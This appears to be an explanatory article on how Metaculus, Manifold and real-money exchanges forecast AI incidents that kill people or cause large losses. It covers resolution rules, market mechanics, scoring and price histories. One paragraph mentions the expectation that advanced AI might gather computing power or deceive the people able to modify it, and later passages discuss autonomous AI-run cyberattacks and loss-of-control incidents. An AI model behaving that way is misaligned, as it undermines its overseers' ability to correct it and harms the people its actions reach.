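# Crowd Forecasts of Deadly or Costly AI Incidents: Metaculus, Manifold and the Real-Money Exchanges

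## How forecasting platforms ask about AI disasters

A forecasting platform is a website where people put probabilities on future events and later find out how accurate they were. Some platforms collect the probabilities directly. Others run prediction markets, where users buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a share serves as the forecast. Since 2021, users of these sites have asked whether an AI system will kill a given number of people, or do a given amount of damage, by a set date. The main questions are on Metaculus and Manifold, where users do not bet real money. The large real-money exchanges are Polymarket and Kalshi.

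### The parts of a question

In July 2025, Manifold listed the question "Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?" Below the title were the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question ends as Yes or No.

The market resolves Yes only if a single incident, accident or catastrophe causes at least $1 billion in damages, so damage from several smaller incidents can't be added together. The market's creator counts each death as $10 million in damages, so 100 deaths would reach the threshold on their own, as would 50 deaths plus $500 million of other damage. The market has six deadlines, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, each with its own probability.

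Under the attribution rule, an incident counts as caused by AI only if it follows directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output and would not have happened without the AI. The system must also be "a sufficiently advanced AI model", which excludes ordinary software bugs and narrow tools such as text recognition. The crash of an aircraft with an AI pilot would qualify, but a disaster that people planned themselves, with an AI as their research assistant, would not.

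Finally, a resolver has to compare the criteria with the news and declare the outcome. On Manifold, this is normally the user who wrote the question. The creator of this market promised not to bet on it, which is reassuring because the same person will decide whether a borderline system was "sufficiently advanced", and therefore which bets win.

Without these parts, forecasters have to guess what a question means. One example is *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), a question proposed on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the crowd-forecasting site of the research institute RAND. It has a rough threshold ("millions") and a rough deadline ("within the next ten years"), but its description is only a link to a news article. Suppose terrorists killed millions of people with a virus they had designed with a chatbot's help. Forecasters could reasonably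 disagree about whether AI had caused the deaths. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) call a draft like this a "proto-question", meaning that its general idea is clear but its wording is too loose to resolve objectively.

Mid-sized disasters are of interest partly because one of them might serve as a warning before a larger one. An accident that killed a few hundred people could lead to regulation or international agreements while these could still help. There would be no such chance if the first serious failure were also the worst. One Manifold market, which had five traders in April 2026, covers whether smaller AI death tolls will come before an event that kills a billion people. A commenter objected that very few people expect Manifold to survive such an event, and suggested a question about a sudden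 disaster with at least 100 deaths instead. Questions with a date and a number are also useful because people can check the forecasts. If someone gives a 45% chance of 100 deaths by the end of 2027, others can score that forecast, which they can't do with a general claim that AI is dangerous.

### Metaculus

Metaculus collects probability forecasts from its users rather than running a market. Users move a slider to the probability they believe and can change or withdraw their forecast until the question closes. Metaculus combines the forecasts into the community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent ones.

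A median is the middle value. In Metaculus's example, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. It would still be 60% if the lowest forecast were 1% instead of 20%, so one extreme forecast has little effect. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%, halfway between the remaining two forecasts. With hundreds of forecasters, one withdrawal would barely change it.

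Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts do not sway later ones. It also excludes bots from that prediction by default. Forecasters earn scores for accuracy and can win prize money in tournaments, but they cannot profit from each other's mistakes by trading.

Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus, but moderators choose which ones to publish and help edit them. *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously*, a proposed question about deaths caused by AI before 2050, was still awaiting approval in December 2024, and nobody could forecast on it until moderators approved it. Only administrators can resolve a question. Metaculus compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the written text wherever they can.

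Metaculus administrators sometimes cannot settle a question. If the facts remain unclear, they resolve it as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them, they annul it. Forecasters get no score in either case. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. Questions about AI disasters seem more likely than most to end this way, because investigators of a crash or a blackout may never agree on how much the software was to blame.

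### Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana (Ṁ). New users receive Ṁ1,000 for free and can buy more, but they cannot exchange mana for cash. According to an April 2026 copy of Manifold's FAQ, anyone can create a market, and its creator resolves it and can use their own judgment. Moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional circumstances. Some creators write their discretion into the rules. In a market on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths before 2036, borderline cases go to "a good-faith judgment by the creator/mods".

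Traders on Manifold buy Yes or No shares. A Yes share pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No, and a No share does the reverse. A Yes share and a No share together are therefore worth Ṁ1, a rule that was already in Manifold's early documentation.

In October 2025, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* showed 25% for the deadline at the end of 2026, so a Yes share for that date cost about Ṁ0.25 and a No share about Ṁ0.75. A trader who thought the true chance was 40% would expect a Yes share to return 0.40 × Ṁ1 = Ṁ0.40 on average, a gain of Ṁ0.15. A trader who thought the chance was 10% would expect Ṁ0.90 from a No share, also a gain of Ṁ0.15. Buying Yes raises the Yes price and buying No lowers it. The price settles where neither side sees enough profit to continue, which is why readers take a price of Ṁ0.25 as a probability of 25%.

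A Manifold price only approximates the probability that traders assign to an event. Traders cannot use mana elsewhere while it is tied up in a market that resolves in 2030, so they may not bother to correct a small mispricing. Manifold lends users mana against their open positions to reduce this problem.

Most markets do not have another person waiting to take the opposite side of every bet. A new bet on Manifold goes first to any limit orders, which are standing offers from other users at a price they have chosen. What remains goes to an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of Yes and No shares and will always trade. For a simple Yes/No market, Manifold's documentation for programmers gives its rule as

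y^p × n^(1−p) = k,

where y and n are the numbers of Yes and No shares in the pool, and p and k stay constant while people trade. When p is one half, this means that the product of y and n stays the same, and the price of a Yes share works out as n / (y + n). A pool of 300 Yes shares and 100 No shares gives 100 / 400, or 0.25. Anyone who buys Yes removes Yes shares from the pool and adds No shares to it, and the price rises.

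Manifold shows a row of unlabelled figures at the top of a market's page. In July 2025, the figures for the billion-dollar market were 70, 2.5k, Ṁ3945 and 2028. In order, they match the fields in Manifold's developer documentation for the number of unique bettors, the mana deposited in the liquidity pool, the volume and the closing time, shown here as a year.

Volume is the total amount people have traded in a market since it opened, so it can only grow. Between July and October 2025, this market's volume rose from Ṁ3,945 to Ṁ5,068, while the number of traders rose from 70 to 71.

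Liquidity is the money available to trade against. Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?* explains that more liquidity makes it harder for one person to skew the probability with a large bet. High trading volume doesn't have the same effect. Manifold's *Does a market’s liquidity increase as more people trade?* gives the example of a market where people have already traded Ṁ100,000. Those trades matched Yes buyers with No buyers, and their shares aren't available to a new trader, who still needs someone willing to trade now. The iter.ca blog post *Judge prediction markets by depth, not volume* therefore recommends measuring the cost of moving the price by two percentage points.

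A thin market has few traders and little liquidity, so a single bet can shift the probability a long way. The billion-dollar market is thinner than its subject might suggest. Its pool is about Ṁ2,500, and each new user starts with Ṁ1,000 for free.

A market's closing year is when trading stops, and it may not match the deadline in the question. This market was due to close in 2028, although two of its deadlines fall in 2029 and 2030. The creator can reopen a closed market and change the closing date.

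### Polymarket and Kalshi

Polymarket and Kalshi apply the same share principle to real money. According to *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Polymarket has run since 2021 as an exchange with an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell, and its users settle trades in USDC, a digital dollar coin. The market's probability is usually taken as the midpoint between the highest price a buyer will pay and the lowest a seller will accept. If those prices are $0.23 and $0.27, the probability is 25%.

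A former chief technology officer of Metaculus reported in Asterisk magazine (2026) that Kalshi and Polymarket handle billions of dollars of trading each month. Sports betting makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, while sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up more than 80% of Polymarket's. Users can't create markets on these exchanges as they can on Manifold, so a question about an AI disaster appears only if the operator lists it. Legal limits on contracts about deaths further restrict what the operator can list.

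Volume figures from these exchanges also need care. Polymarket records each trade as two entries, one for each side, and Paradigm's *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (2025) found that analysts often add up both, so a sale of $4.13 counts as $8.26 of volume.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, a platform that gives a probability of 25% on each of 100 questions is well calibrated at that level if about 25 of them resolve as Yes. If only 10 do, those forecasts were too high.

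The outcome of a single question cannot show whether forecasts are well calibrated, because a forecast of 25% is compatible with either outcome. Bosse and colleagues note that it takes results from many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a badly calibrated 60% one. Calibration is therefore hard to judge for AI disasters, where few questions have ended and many overlap.

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% scores (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 if the answer is No and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 if it is Yes. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the answer is.

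Researchers average the Brier score over many questions. Metaculus reports an average of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. About 30% of Metaculus's Yes/No questions resolve Yes, according to Bosse and colleagues. A forecaster who answered 30% to every question in a set with that share would average 0.21, roughly twice the community's score. That forecaster would still be perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the events would happen. Unlike calibration alone, the Brier score rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

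Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are, which the Asterisk analysis gives as a reason why platforms are difficult to compare. The Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community gave it a 1% chance, and it resolved No in January 2025. That forecast scores 0.0001, close to perfect, but anyone who thought such an attack far-fetched would have scored about as well.

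## The two Metaculus questions on an AI malfunction before 2032

Two of the best-known questions of this kind are on Metaculus, and both are about whether an AI malfunction will cause a disaster before 2032. The first requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the second at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. In October 2025, the community prediction was 80% for the first and 40% for the second.

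### From the draft to the published wording

In August 2021, someone posted a draft forecasting question on an online forum about AI risk. The question was about an event "precipitated by AI" that would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage by 2032. The poster wanted wording that would let the question resolve clearly, and was also looking for examples of near-term accidents that might convince the wider public that alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, is a serious one.

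One commenter brought up MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. MCAS automatically pushed the plane's nose down in response to faulty sensor readings before two crashes, which killed 189 people in 2018 and 157 in 2019. Either crash would have passed the 100-death threshold. The commenter wondered how much AI a system like this would need before such a crash counted.

The draft's author wasn't sure, and found no mention of machine learning in descriptions of MCAS. The commenter agreed that MCAS itself was not AI, but had in mind a future aircraft with a simple AI component. If the component worked about as well as its engineers expected but they had built it into the plane badly, passengers would die because of how a company used AI, even though the AI itself had done nothing surprising. The commenter thought the question should separate this case from one where people needed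 a trustworthy AI and it unexpectedly failed.

The published titles make roughly that distinction by adding the word "malfunction". Both begin "Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction", and then give the deaths and damage required. They also use "before 2032" instead of the draft's "by 2032", so the last day that counts is 31 December 2031.

Another commenter objected to the purpose of the question. A fire alarm lets people leave a building without feeling foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, whereas people can argue about what smoke under a door means. The commenter thought that AI accidents would be like smoke at best, and quoted an essay which argues that no event will ever make it socially safe to act on the danger of advanced AI. The draft's author agreed that nobody can count on a fire alarm, but not that one is impossible. The objection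 did not help with the wording, because a question about 100 deaths can resolve cleanly even if people still argue about what the deaths mean.

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to gather computing power or deceive the people who might modify them, since both would help with almost any goal. One commenter expected early signs of this to appear in small experiments that only specialists would hear about, and thought that if a deceptive AI did $1 billion of damage, it would probably be too late to learn from it. On this view, a Yes could come from a crash or a software failure that has little to do with the dangers that worry alignment researchers most.

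Another suggestion was to count addiction to algorithmic feeds as a harm, perhaps measured by time spent on devices. The draft's author rejected this because screen time can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and people disagree about whether more of it is bad. Deaths and financial losses are easier to count, though the cause of a death can be just as hard to establish as the cause of a rise in screen time.

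### What the thresholds and exclusions mean

Either deaths or damage alone can produce a Yes. An accident with 50 deaths and $500 million of damage would meet neither threshold on the 100-death question, but it would be enough for Manifold's billion-dollar market, which adds the two together. Damage is measured in 2021 dollars, so a loss late in the period has to be well above $1 billion in the dollars of the year it occurs.

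The 1,000-death question requires ten times as many deaths as the 100-death question, or 200 times as much damage ($200 billion rather than $1 billion). Many accidents that kill nobody could cost $1 billion, so the 100-death question is easier to meet through damage than through deaths. Only a national or international disaster is likely to cost $200 billion, so the 1,000-death question may well be easier to meet through deaths.

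To count, an event must involve an AI system "behaving unexpectedly". It does not count if a human ordered the AI to cause the disaster, or if the disaster was due to human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI's behaviour properly.

The first exclusion limits the questions to AI systems that go wrong, leaving out harm done by people using working systems. The second is harder to apply, because investigators of a serious accident usually find that someone missed a warning or skipped a check. If any such lapse excludes an event, very few accidents will count. A more lenient administrator might exclude an event only if negligence was the main cause. Metaculus may not have to choose between these readings until after a disaster, and its choice could decide how the questions resolve.

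It is also unclear who has to be surprised. MCAS followed its programming, but many pilots did not know that it existed. A machine-learning version could surprise the crew in the same way while behaving as its designers intended. A resulting crash would probably not count if the designers' expectations matter, because it would be a design error, but it might count if the crew's expectations do.

### Three invented incidents

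#### A hospital triage model

A hospital chain uses an AI model to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. After an update, the model starts giving low priority to patients with early signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Over six months, 120 of these patients die who would otherwise have lived.

The number of deaths is high enough, nobody ordered the harm, and the model behaved unexpectedly. The six months are a problem because a slow fault like this one takes time to kill 100 people, and the longer it continues, the more it looks as if nobody was monitoring the model. If the hospitals never compared the model's rankings with what happened to the patients, that failure could exclude the deaths. If they ran sensible checks that missed the error, the case for Yes is much stronger.

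An administrator would also have to decide whether 120 deaths in different hospitals are a single event. The administrator could reasonably count them as one, since the same faulty update caused them all. But investigators might know the total only from statistics and be unable to identify which patients died because of the model.

#### A cyberattack ordered by criminals

If a criminal group told AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks by themselves, to break into payment companies and lock their computers, the attack should not count as a malfunction, because the AI followed orders. This would be true even if the agents chose the targets, wrote the malicious code and did $3 billion of damage. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) was much broader in this respect. It covered attacks that used large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots,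 "in some important way", and its title did not mention a malfunction.

The case would be difficult if the criminals had told the agents to attack one company and leave a power grid alone, but the agents had spread to the grid anyway. The criminals would have ordered some harm, but the disaster would have come from behaviour they didn't want. Forecasters could reasonably argue for either answer.

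#### A trading agent

A bank's AI agent misreads a data feed and sells shares at absurdly low prices. Other automated traders follow, and listed companies lose $300 billion of market value in an afternoon. Prices recover the next morning, but by then the bank has lost $2 billion.

The trading agent's behavior counts as a malfunction as long as the bank had not removed the usual limits on what it could trade. The main problem is how to measure the damage. If a temporary fall in share prices counts, the event passes even the $200 billion threshold. If only lasting losses count, the bank's $2 billion loss might still meet the damage threshold in the 100-death question. But whoever bought the cheap shares gained much of what the bank lost, so the damage to the economy as a whole could be far smaller.

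In early 2025, technology companies lost roughly $1 trillion of market value after a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became popular. That loss does not count for either Metaculus question, because investors were reacting to an AI that worked well.

### The forecasts since 2024

The dated figures for the two questions are sparse:

| Date | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion |
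|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | no figure available | 25% |
| Early 2025 | 80% | 25% |
| October 2025 | 80% | 40% |

The October 2024 figure comes from a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, who quoted it while estimating the risk of much larger AI disasters. Metaculus displayed the October 2025 figures in a list of similar questions beside dschwarz and will_aldred's question on AI cyberattacks. Another such list from that autumn also has the 1,000-death question at 40%.

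No dated values seem to be available between the August 2021 draft and the end of 2023, so it is unclear whether the 100-death question started near 80% or rose to that level later, for example after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

No figure is available for 2026 either. A June 2026 list of AI questions on Metaculus includes neither of the two, but it does include a related one, on whether AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe killed at least a tenth of humanity. The community prediction on that question fell from 40% in early 2025 to 25% in June 2026. The forecasts for 2032 may have changed too, so 80% and 40% are best read as figures for autumn 2025.

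The forecast was 80% both at the start of 2025 and in October. Because less time remained by October, the same probability implied a slightly higher yearly rate of disaster, about 23% compared with 21%.

Other forecasters have been less pessimistic about similar events. In a mid-2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Metaculus forecast for the 100-death question is higher, although that question's deadline is 19 years earlier. Its $1 billion damage threshold, a hundredth of the survey's, may be part of the reason. But the exclusions for orders and negligence should make a Yes less likely. Some Metaculus users may have forecast mainly from the title, which omits these exclusions.

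### How many people made the forecasts

In October 2025, Metaculus showed 141 forecasters for the 100-death question and 41 for the 1,000-death question. It did not label these numbers, but the same kind of list has an unlabelled 54 beside a question about an engineered pandemic, and that question's page, *By five years after AGI, will an engineered pandemic have infected* (Metaculus, 2024), gives 54 as its total number of forecasters. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people.) *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) has a similar list, in which the word "forecasters" follows the number for questions with a date as their answer.

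The number of forecasters does not show how recent the forecasts are, because it stays the same when someone changes an earlier forecast. The pandemic question had 54 forecasters in two snapshots, but its community prediction was 3% in one and 5% in the other. So although the count for the 1,000-death question stayed at 41, that doesn't mean its forecasters had stopped paying attention.

Forty-one forecasters is a small number for a Metaculus question. In June 2026, the question about whether AI would cause a global catastrophe had 468.

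### What the gap says about middling disasters

Any event large enough for the 1,000-death question is also large enough for the 100-death question. If the two forecasts are consistent, the difference between them is the chance that at least one AI malfunction passes the lower threshold before 2032 but none passes the higher one. This chance was 55% (80% − 25%) in early 2025 and had fallen to 40% (80% − 40%) by October.

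These are probabilities that the *worst* malfunction will be middling. The chance that a middling disaster happens at all could be higher, because one could come before a larger disaster. For example, an accident that kills 300 people in 2028 might precede one that kills 5,000 in 2030. The implied chance of at least one middling disaster was therefore between 55% and 80% in early 2025, and between 40% and 80% by October. If such an accident is valuable as a warning, these ranges matter more than the gap, although we can't tell from the two questions which disaster would come first.

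The gap shrank because the forecast for the 1,000-death question rose from 25% to 40% while the other stayed at 80%. The implied chance of no qualifying disaster was therefore 20% both times, but forecasters came to expect a worse disaster if one occurred. The chance that at least one malfunction would pass the higher threshold, given that at least one passed the lower, rose from about 31% (25 / 80) in early 2025 to 50% (40 / 80) in October.

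Perhaps forecasters had come to expect more powerful AI before 2032, which would make very large accidents more plausible. The Samotsvety estimates from October 2024 show how strongly a forecast can depend on this. The group was considering whether AI would cause more than a million deaths in any single year of the next ten, and it included wars fought with AI. One member gave a 40% chance that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would arrive in that time. If it did, this member put the chance of a million deaths at 70%, and otherwise at 20%. The total is

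0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

The same forecaster would have answered 70% if certain that superintelligence would arrive. The group's six estimates ranged from 1% to 40%, and the combined figure was about 10%.

However, a general increase in worry does not perfectly fit the Metaculus figures. More powerful AI should also make smaller disasters more likely, but the forecast on the 100-death question did not change. Both forecasts could be right only if almost all of the extra risk fell in futures where forecasters already expected a mid-sized disaster.

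The difference may instead come from who was forecasting. At least 100 of the 141 people who forecast on the 100-death question had never forecast on the other question. Subtracting one community prediction from the other therefore compares two different groups, and nothing on Metaculus forces their forecasts to be consistent.

With so few forecasters, a handful of people could have caused the whole rise. The median of 41 forecasts is the 21st in order. If five people below the middle switch to very high probabilities, the forecast that was 26th becomes the median. The size of that change depends on how spread out the forecasts are. On the question about AI as the cause of a global catastrophe, the middle half of the forecasts in early 2025 ran from 15% to 75%. If 41 forecasts were spread evenly with that same range for the middle half, those near the middle would be about three percentage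 points apart. Moving five places would then raise the median by 15 points, enough to take it from 25% to 40%. Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight, so even fewer people might have been enough.

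## Manifold's year-by-year market on $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths

Oleg Eterevsky's Manifold market on $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths covers disasters of roughly the same size as Metaculus's 100-death question, but more kinds of them. Metaculus excludes harm that a human ordered or that resulted from negligence, but Eterevsky has told traders that both can count. The market also has six deadlines instead of one, so its prices show when traders expect a disaster as well as how likely they think it is.

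### What counts as a $1 billion incident

Eterevsky counts each death as $10 million and adds it to other damage. That rate is close to the values US government agencies use when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the lives it would save. Eterevsky did not set a rate for injuries or say whether compensation for victims' families counts on top of the $10 million. The threshold also isn't tied to a particular year's dollars, so inflation makes it slightly easier to reach each year. The Metaculus questions avoid this by using 2021 dollars.

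Besides the crash of an AI-piloted aircraft, Eterevsky's examples on the Manifold page include the collapse of an AI-designed building and a chatbot persuading 100 people to kill themselves. Another example is a strike by AI-controlled military hardware that its operators did not intend, provided the strike would not have happened under manual control. The examples also include an AI-led cyberattack that takes down a widely used service such as Gmail or causes a major leak, if the attack would have been impossible without AI.

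The chatbot example is hard to reconcile with the rule that only a single event counts, because the hundred people would presumably die in different places over weeks or months, each after a separate conversation. If Eterevsky would treat those deaths as one incident, a shared cause seems to be enough, and the 120 sepsis deaths in the invented hospital case would probably count as one incident too. By the same reasoning, 100 separate fatal crashes caused by one flaw in a company's self-driving software might also count as one, but it is not obvious that Eterevsky would accept that.

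The system at fault also has to be "sufficiently advanced", which rules out any "simple narrow-purpose ML model". A narrow-purpose system can still qualify if it isn't simple, since one of the qualifying examples is an AI pilot. In a comment, Eterevsky instead wrote of a "sufficiently general" AI. A modern chatbot would pass either test, but a system that does one difficult job well, such as running a power grid, might be advanced without being general.

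Most stock-market losses do not count. Eterevsky rules out a fall in a company's share price caused by something its AI said, or a temporary, "zero-sum" crash like the one in May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. In the invented case of the bank's trading agent, these rules would exclude the $300 billion in losses that the market recovered the next morning, but perhaps not the bank's own $2 billion loss.

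Harm from deepfakes and AI-generated libel counts if an AI largely leads the campaign, even if people started it, but not if people use the AI as a tool, like Photoshop.

### Eterevsky's rulings in the comments

Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* makes creators responsible for clarifying criteria that prove too vague, and Eterevsky has answered several questions about borderline cases. The market's description includes only one of these answers, from February 2025, as an AI-written summary. Traders have to read the comments to find the others, most of which were about a year old in April 2025, judging by the ages Manifold displayed beside them.

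#### Code that a human reviewed

In the summer of 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and cost businesses billions of dollars. A trader suggested that the incident might already qualify if ChatGPT or a similar model had written the bug. Eterevsky was "hesitant to fully attribute" the failure to AI if a person had reviewed, edited and submitted the code, reasoning that nobody blames smart autocomplete for bugs in their programs.

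A trader can infer that human review counts against a Yes resolution, but not how much review is needed to prevent one. A programmer who reworks an AI's draft line by line fits Eterevsky's description well. Another might skim ten thousand lines from an AI agent and approve them all, which is technically a review but involves no editing.

If nobody checked the AI, the incident is more likely to count. One trader's example of an ambiguous case was an accident in which people failed to check on an AI even though their contract required it. Eterevsky said this sounded like "a clear YES". The same bug could therefore count at a careless company but not at a careful one. On Metaculus, carelessness can exclude an accident, so the two platforms could resolve their questions in opposite ways after the same disaster.

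#### A bomb built with a chatbot's help

Eterevsky would not count an attack in which terrorists used ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb, because they could have followed a manual instead. The attack would count if ChatGPT invented a new type of bomb that allowed a much bigger explosion.

#### A disaster that a human ordered

In early 2025, a trader asked whether a disaster would count if someone instructed an AI to cause it. Eterevsky replied that it depends on who does the planning. The disaster counts if the human gives the order without specifying any details, but not if the AI is only a research assistant without overall control. The invented cyberattack on payment companies, in which criminals gave the order but AI agents chose the targets and wrote the code, would probably count in this market, although it should not on Metaculus.

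This ruling is hard to reconcile with the one about bombs. Suppose terrorists plan an attack themselves but use a bomb that ChatGPT invented. The attack would count under the bomb ruling, because the AI made the explosion bigger, but not under the planning ruling, because the AI had no control over the plan. The planning ruling would probably prevail because it is more recent and appears in the market's description, but Eterevsky has not withdrawn the other one. The conflict would matter a great deal after a biological attack, because a model might supply the hardest scientific step while people did everything else.

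Traders can use these answers to guess which way Eterevsky leans, but they are too tentative to treat as commitments. The answers also don't specify how to measure the damage. A day without Gmail might cost its users billions of dollars if every lost working hour counts, but far less if people catch up the next day.

### Years with only borderline incidents

Eterevsky plans to resolve a year as N/A if it has at least one borderline incident and no incident that AI unambiguously caused. In Eterevsky's example, 2024 and 2025 resolve No because nothing happened, 2026 resolves N/A because an incident that year is hard to categorize, and both 2027 and 2028 resolve Yes because of a clear case in 2027.

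Resolving a market N/A cancels its bets. According to an April 2026 copy of Manifold's *FAQ*, traders get their mana back, and anyone who sold shares at a profit has to return the profit.

Because each option covers a year "or earlier", a borderline incident in 2026 would also affect the later deadlines. The 2027 option would include the same incident, so under a consistent reading of the rule it could resolve only as Yes or N/A, and anyone who had bet No on it could no longer win.

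This makes the prices harder to interpret. A trader who expects a refund after N/A only has to compare the chances of Yes and No, so the fair price of a Yes share is

chance of Yes / (chance of Yes + chance of No).

Suppose traders believe there is a 20% chance of a clear AI disaster by the end of 2026, a 20% chance of borderline incidents only, and a 60% chance of neither. A Yes share is then worth 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%. That was the actual price in October 2025, so the price is compatible with a chance of a clear disaster below 25%.

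*How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay on Manifold by one of the site's users, explains that N/A can distort a price if it is more likely when the answer would have been No than when it would have been Yes. That is the case here, because a clear disaster overrides any borderline ones, so N/A only replaces a No. The user accepts N/A when a creator has announced the condition in advance, as Eterevsky did, but added in the discussion that the condition should not bias the price.

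The essay recommends resolving ambiguous outcomes to a percentage instead, and one trader asked Eterevsky to do this. Eterevsky thought choosing an exact percentage would be too subjective, but was willing to try 50%. With the same beliefs as before, a Yes share would then be worth 0.20 + (0.20 × 0.50) = 0.30. Traders who agreed on the risk could therefore disagree by five percentage points on the price if they expected different rules.

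Eterevsky may not be able to use N/A anyway. In its FAQ, Manifold reserves it for moderators and staff and warns creators not to rely on it. Under Manifold's rules, moderators first try to get the creator to decide when a market's criteria are unclear. If that fails, three moderators can settle on an interpretation unanimously, and they use N/A only if they disagree.

### How the prices changed in 2025

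On 7 April 2025, the prices ranged from 15% for the end of 2025 to 71% for the end of 2030. All six were the same on 12 and 22 July. By 30 October, the prices for 2025 and 2026 had fallen, while the others had stayed the same or risen. The third column below is an estimate of what the prices would have been if traders had adjusted them only for 100 days passing without a disaster.

| Deadline (end of year) | April and July 2025 | Expected on 30 October from time alone | Actual on 30 October |
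|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 6% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 27% | 25% |
| 2027 | 45% | 39% | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% | 48% | 54% |
| 2029 | 55% | 50% | 62% |
| 2030 | 71% | 68% | 71% |

The 2025 option had 162 days left on 22 July but only 62 on 30 October. If the risk was the same every day, a 15% chance over 162 days implies a chance of about 9.5% over the first 100. Once those 100 days had passed without an incident, the chance of one in the remaining 62 was about 6%.

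The quiet period should have lowered the other prices too, because each of those options also included the 100 days. For 2026, the calculation is

(34% − 9.5%) / (100% − 9.5%) = 27%.

The division makes the remaining possibilities add up to 100% again. The same calculation lowers the 2030 price only from 71% to 68%, because most of the period before that deadline was still to come.

Time alone therefore explains nearly all of the fall in the near years. It also explains why the far years should have fallen less, but not why they did not fall at all. It seems likely that nobody had updated some of the prices, because 2027 and 2030 were at exactly the same figures as in April. Traders bet on each option separately, so selling Yes shares for 2025 does not automatically lower the price for 2030. A less likely explanation is that traders had become more worried about the later years, by just enough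 to cancel out the quiet months.

The rise for 2029 looks more like a correction than a response to news. In July, the 2029 price was only two points above the price for 2028 and 16 points below the price for 2030, as if traders expected 2029 to be unusually safe. By October, it was roughly halfway between the two. Eterevsky's example of the N/A rule stopped at 2028, so 2029 and 2030 may have been added later, which would also explain why the market closes in 2028.

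Very little trading took place over these months. Volume was Ṁ3,843 on 7 April, only about Ṁ100 higher on 12 July, and unchanged ten days later. By 30 October it had risen about another Ṁ1,100, so more than a fifth of all trading since the market opened took place in just over three months. Only one new trader had joined, and these bets may have come from existing traders or almost entirely from the newcomer.

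A new user could have made every price change in the table with their free Ṁ1,000. If the six options share the Ṁ2,500 liquidity pool equally and no limit orders are in the way, the market maker's formula implies that spending about Ṁ140 on No shares would move 2026 from 34% to 25%. Moving 2025 from 15% to 8% would take about Ṁ420, and all four changes together would take about Ṁ640.

### After October 2025

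Neither dated prices for 2026 nor the outcome of the 2025 option seems to be available. With two months to go, traders gave the 2025 option only an 8% chance. If it resolved No, the October prices imply a chance of about 18% for 2026 alone.

A related Manifold market, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, provides some evidence about 2026. It covers incidents that cause over $100 million in damages during that year. The price was 22% on 19 April 2026, with 23 traders, and 25% on 9 May, with 26. This price can't substitute for the one in Eterevsky's market because the rules differ too much. The threshold is a tenth of the size, which should make a Yes more likely, but the rules exclude misuse by humans and systems that operate as designed. They also include economic harm from market disruptions, most of which Eterevsky leaves out.

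Both figures also predate the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026. In October, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported a former White House cyber chief's warning that autonomous attacks had already arrived. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay.) By the end of November, security firms could not handle all the victims asking for help, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

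This news would have given traders a reason to buy Yes for 2026, though a weaker one than the headlines might suggest. A hundred separate attacks that each cost $10 million would not count. The 84% of ransomware attacks linked to AI were not necessarily led by it, since criminals might have used a chatbot only to write emails. Eterevsky also requires that an attack would have been impossible without AI, which could exclude faster or cheaper versions of attacks that skilled criminals already carry out.

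An autonomous attack would have a better chance of a Yes resolution. If criminals gave AI agents only a goal, and the agents planned and carried out an attack that shut down a major cloud provider for several days, the damage could plausibly pass $1 billion in one event. Eterevsky's ruling on planning would also favour a Yes. It might be hardest to establish that a skilled human team could not have done the same thing.

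## Markets on death tolls from one hundred to one billion

Eterevsky's market varies the deadline for a disaster of fixed size. Another Manifold user, ScroogeMcDuck, created markets that vary the death toll instead. In one set of eight, traders bet on whether an AI disaster will kill at least a given number of people before 2040, with the threshold rising tenfold each time from 100 to one billion. A second set covers the same question for the years before 2029. The prices in each set form a curve that shows how quickly traders think the risk falls as disasters get larger.

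### A power law or a jump

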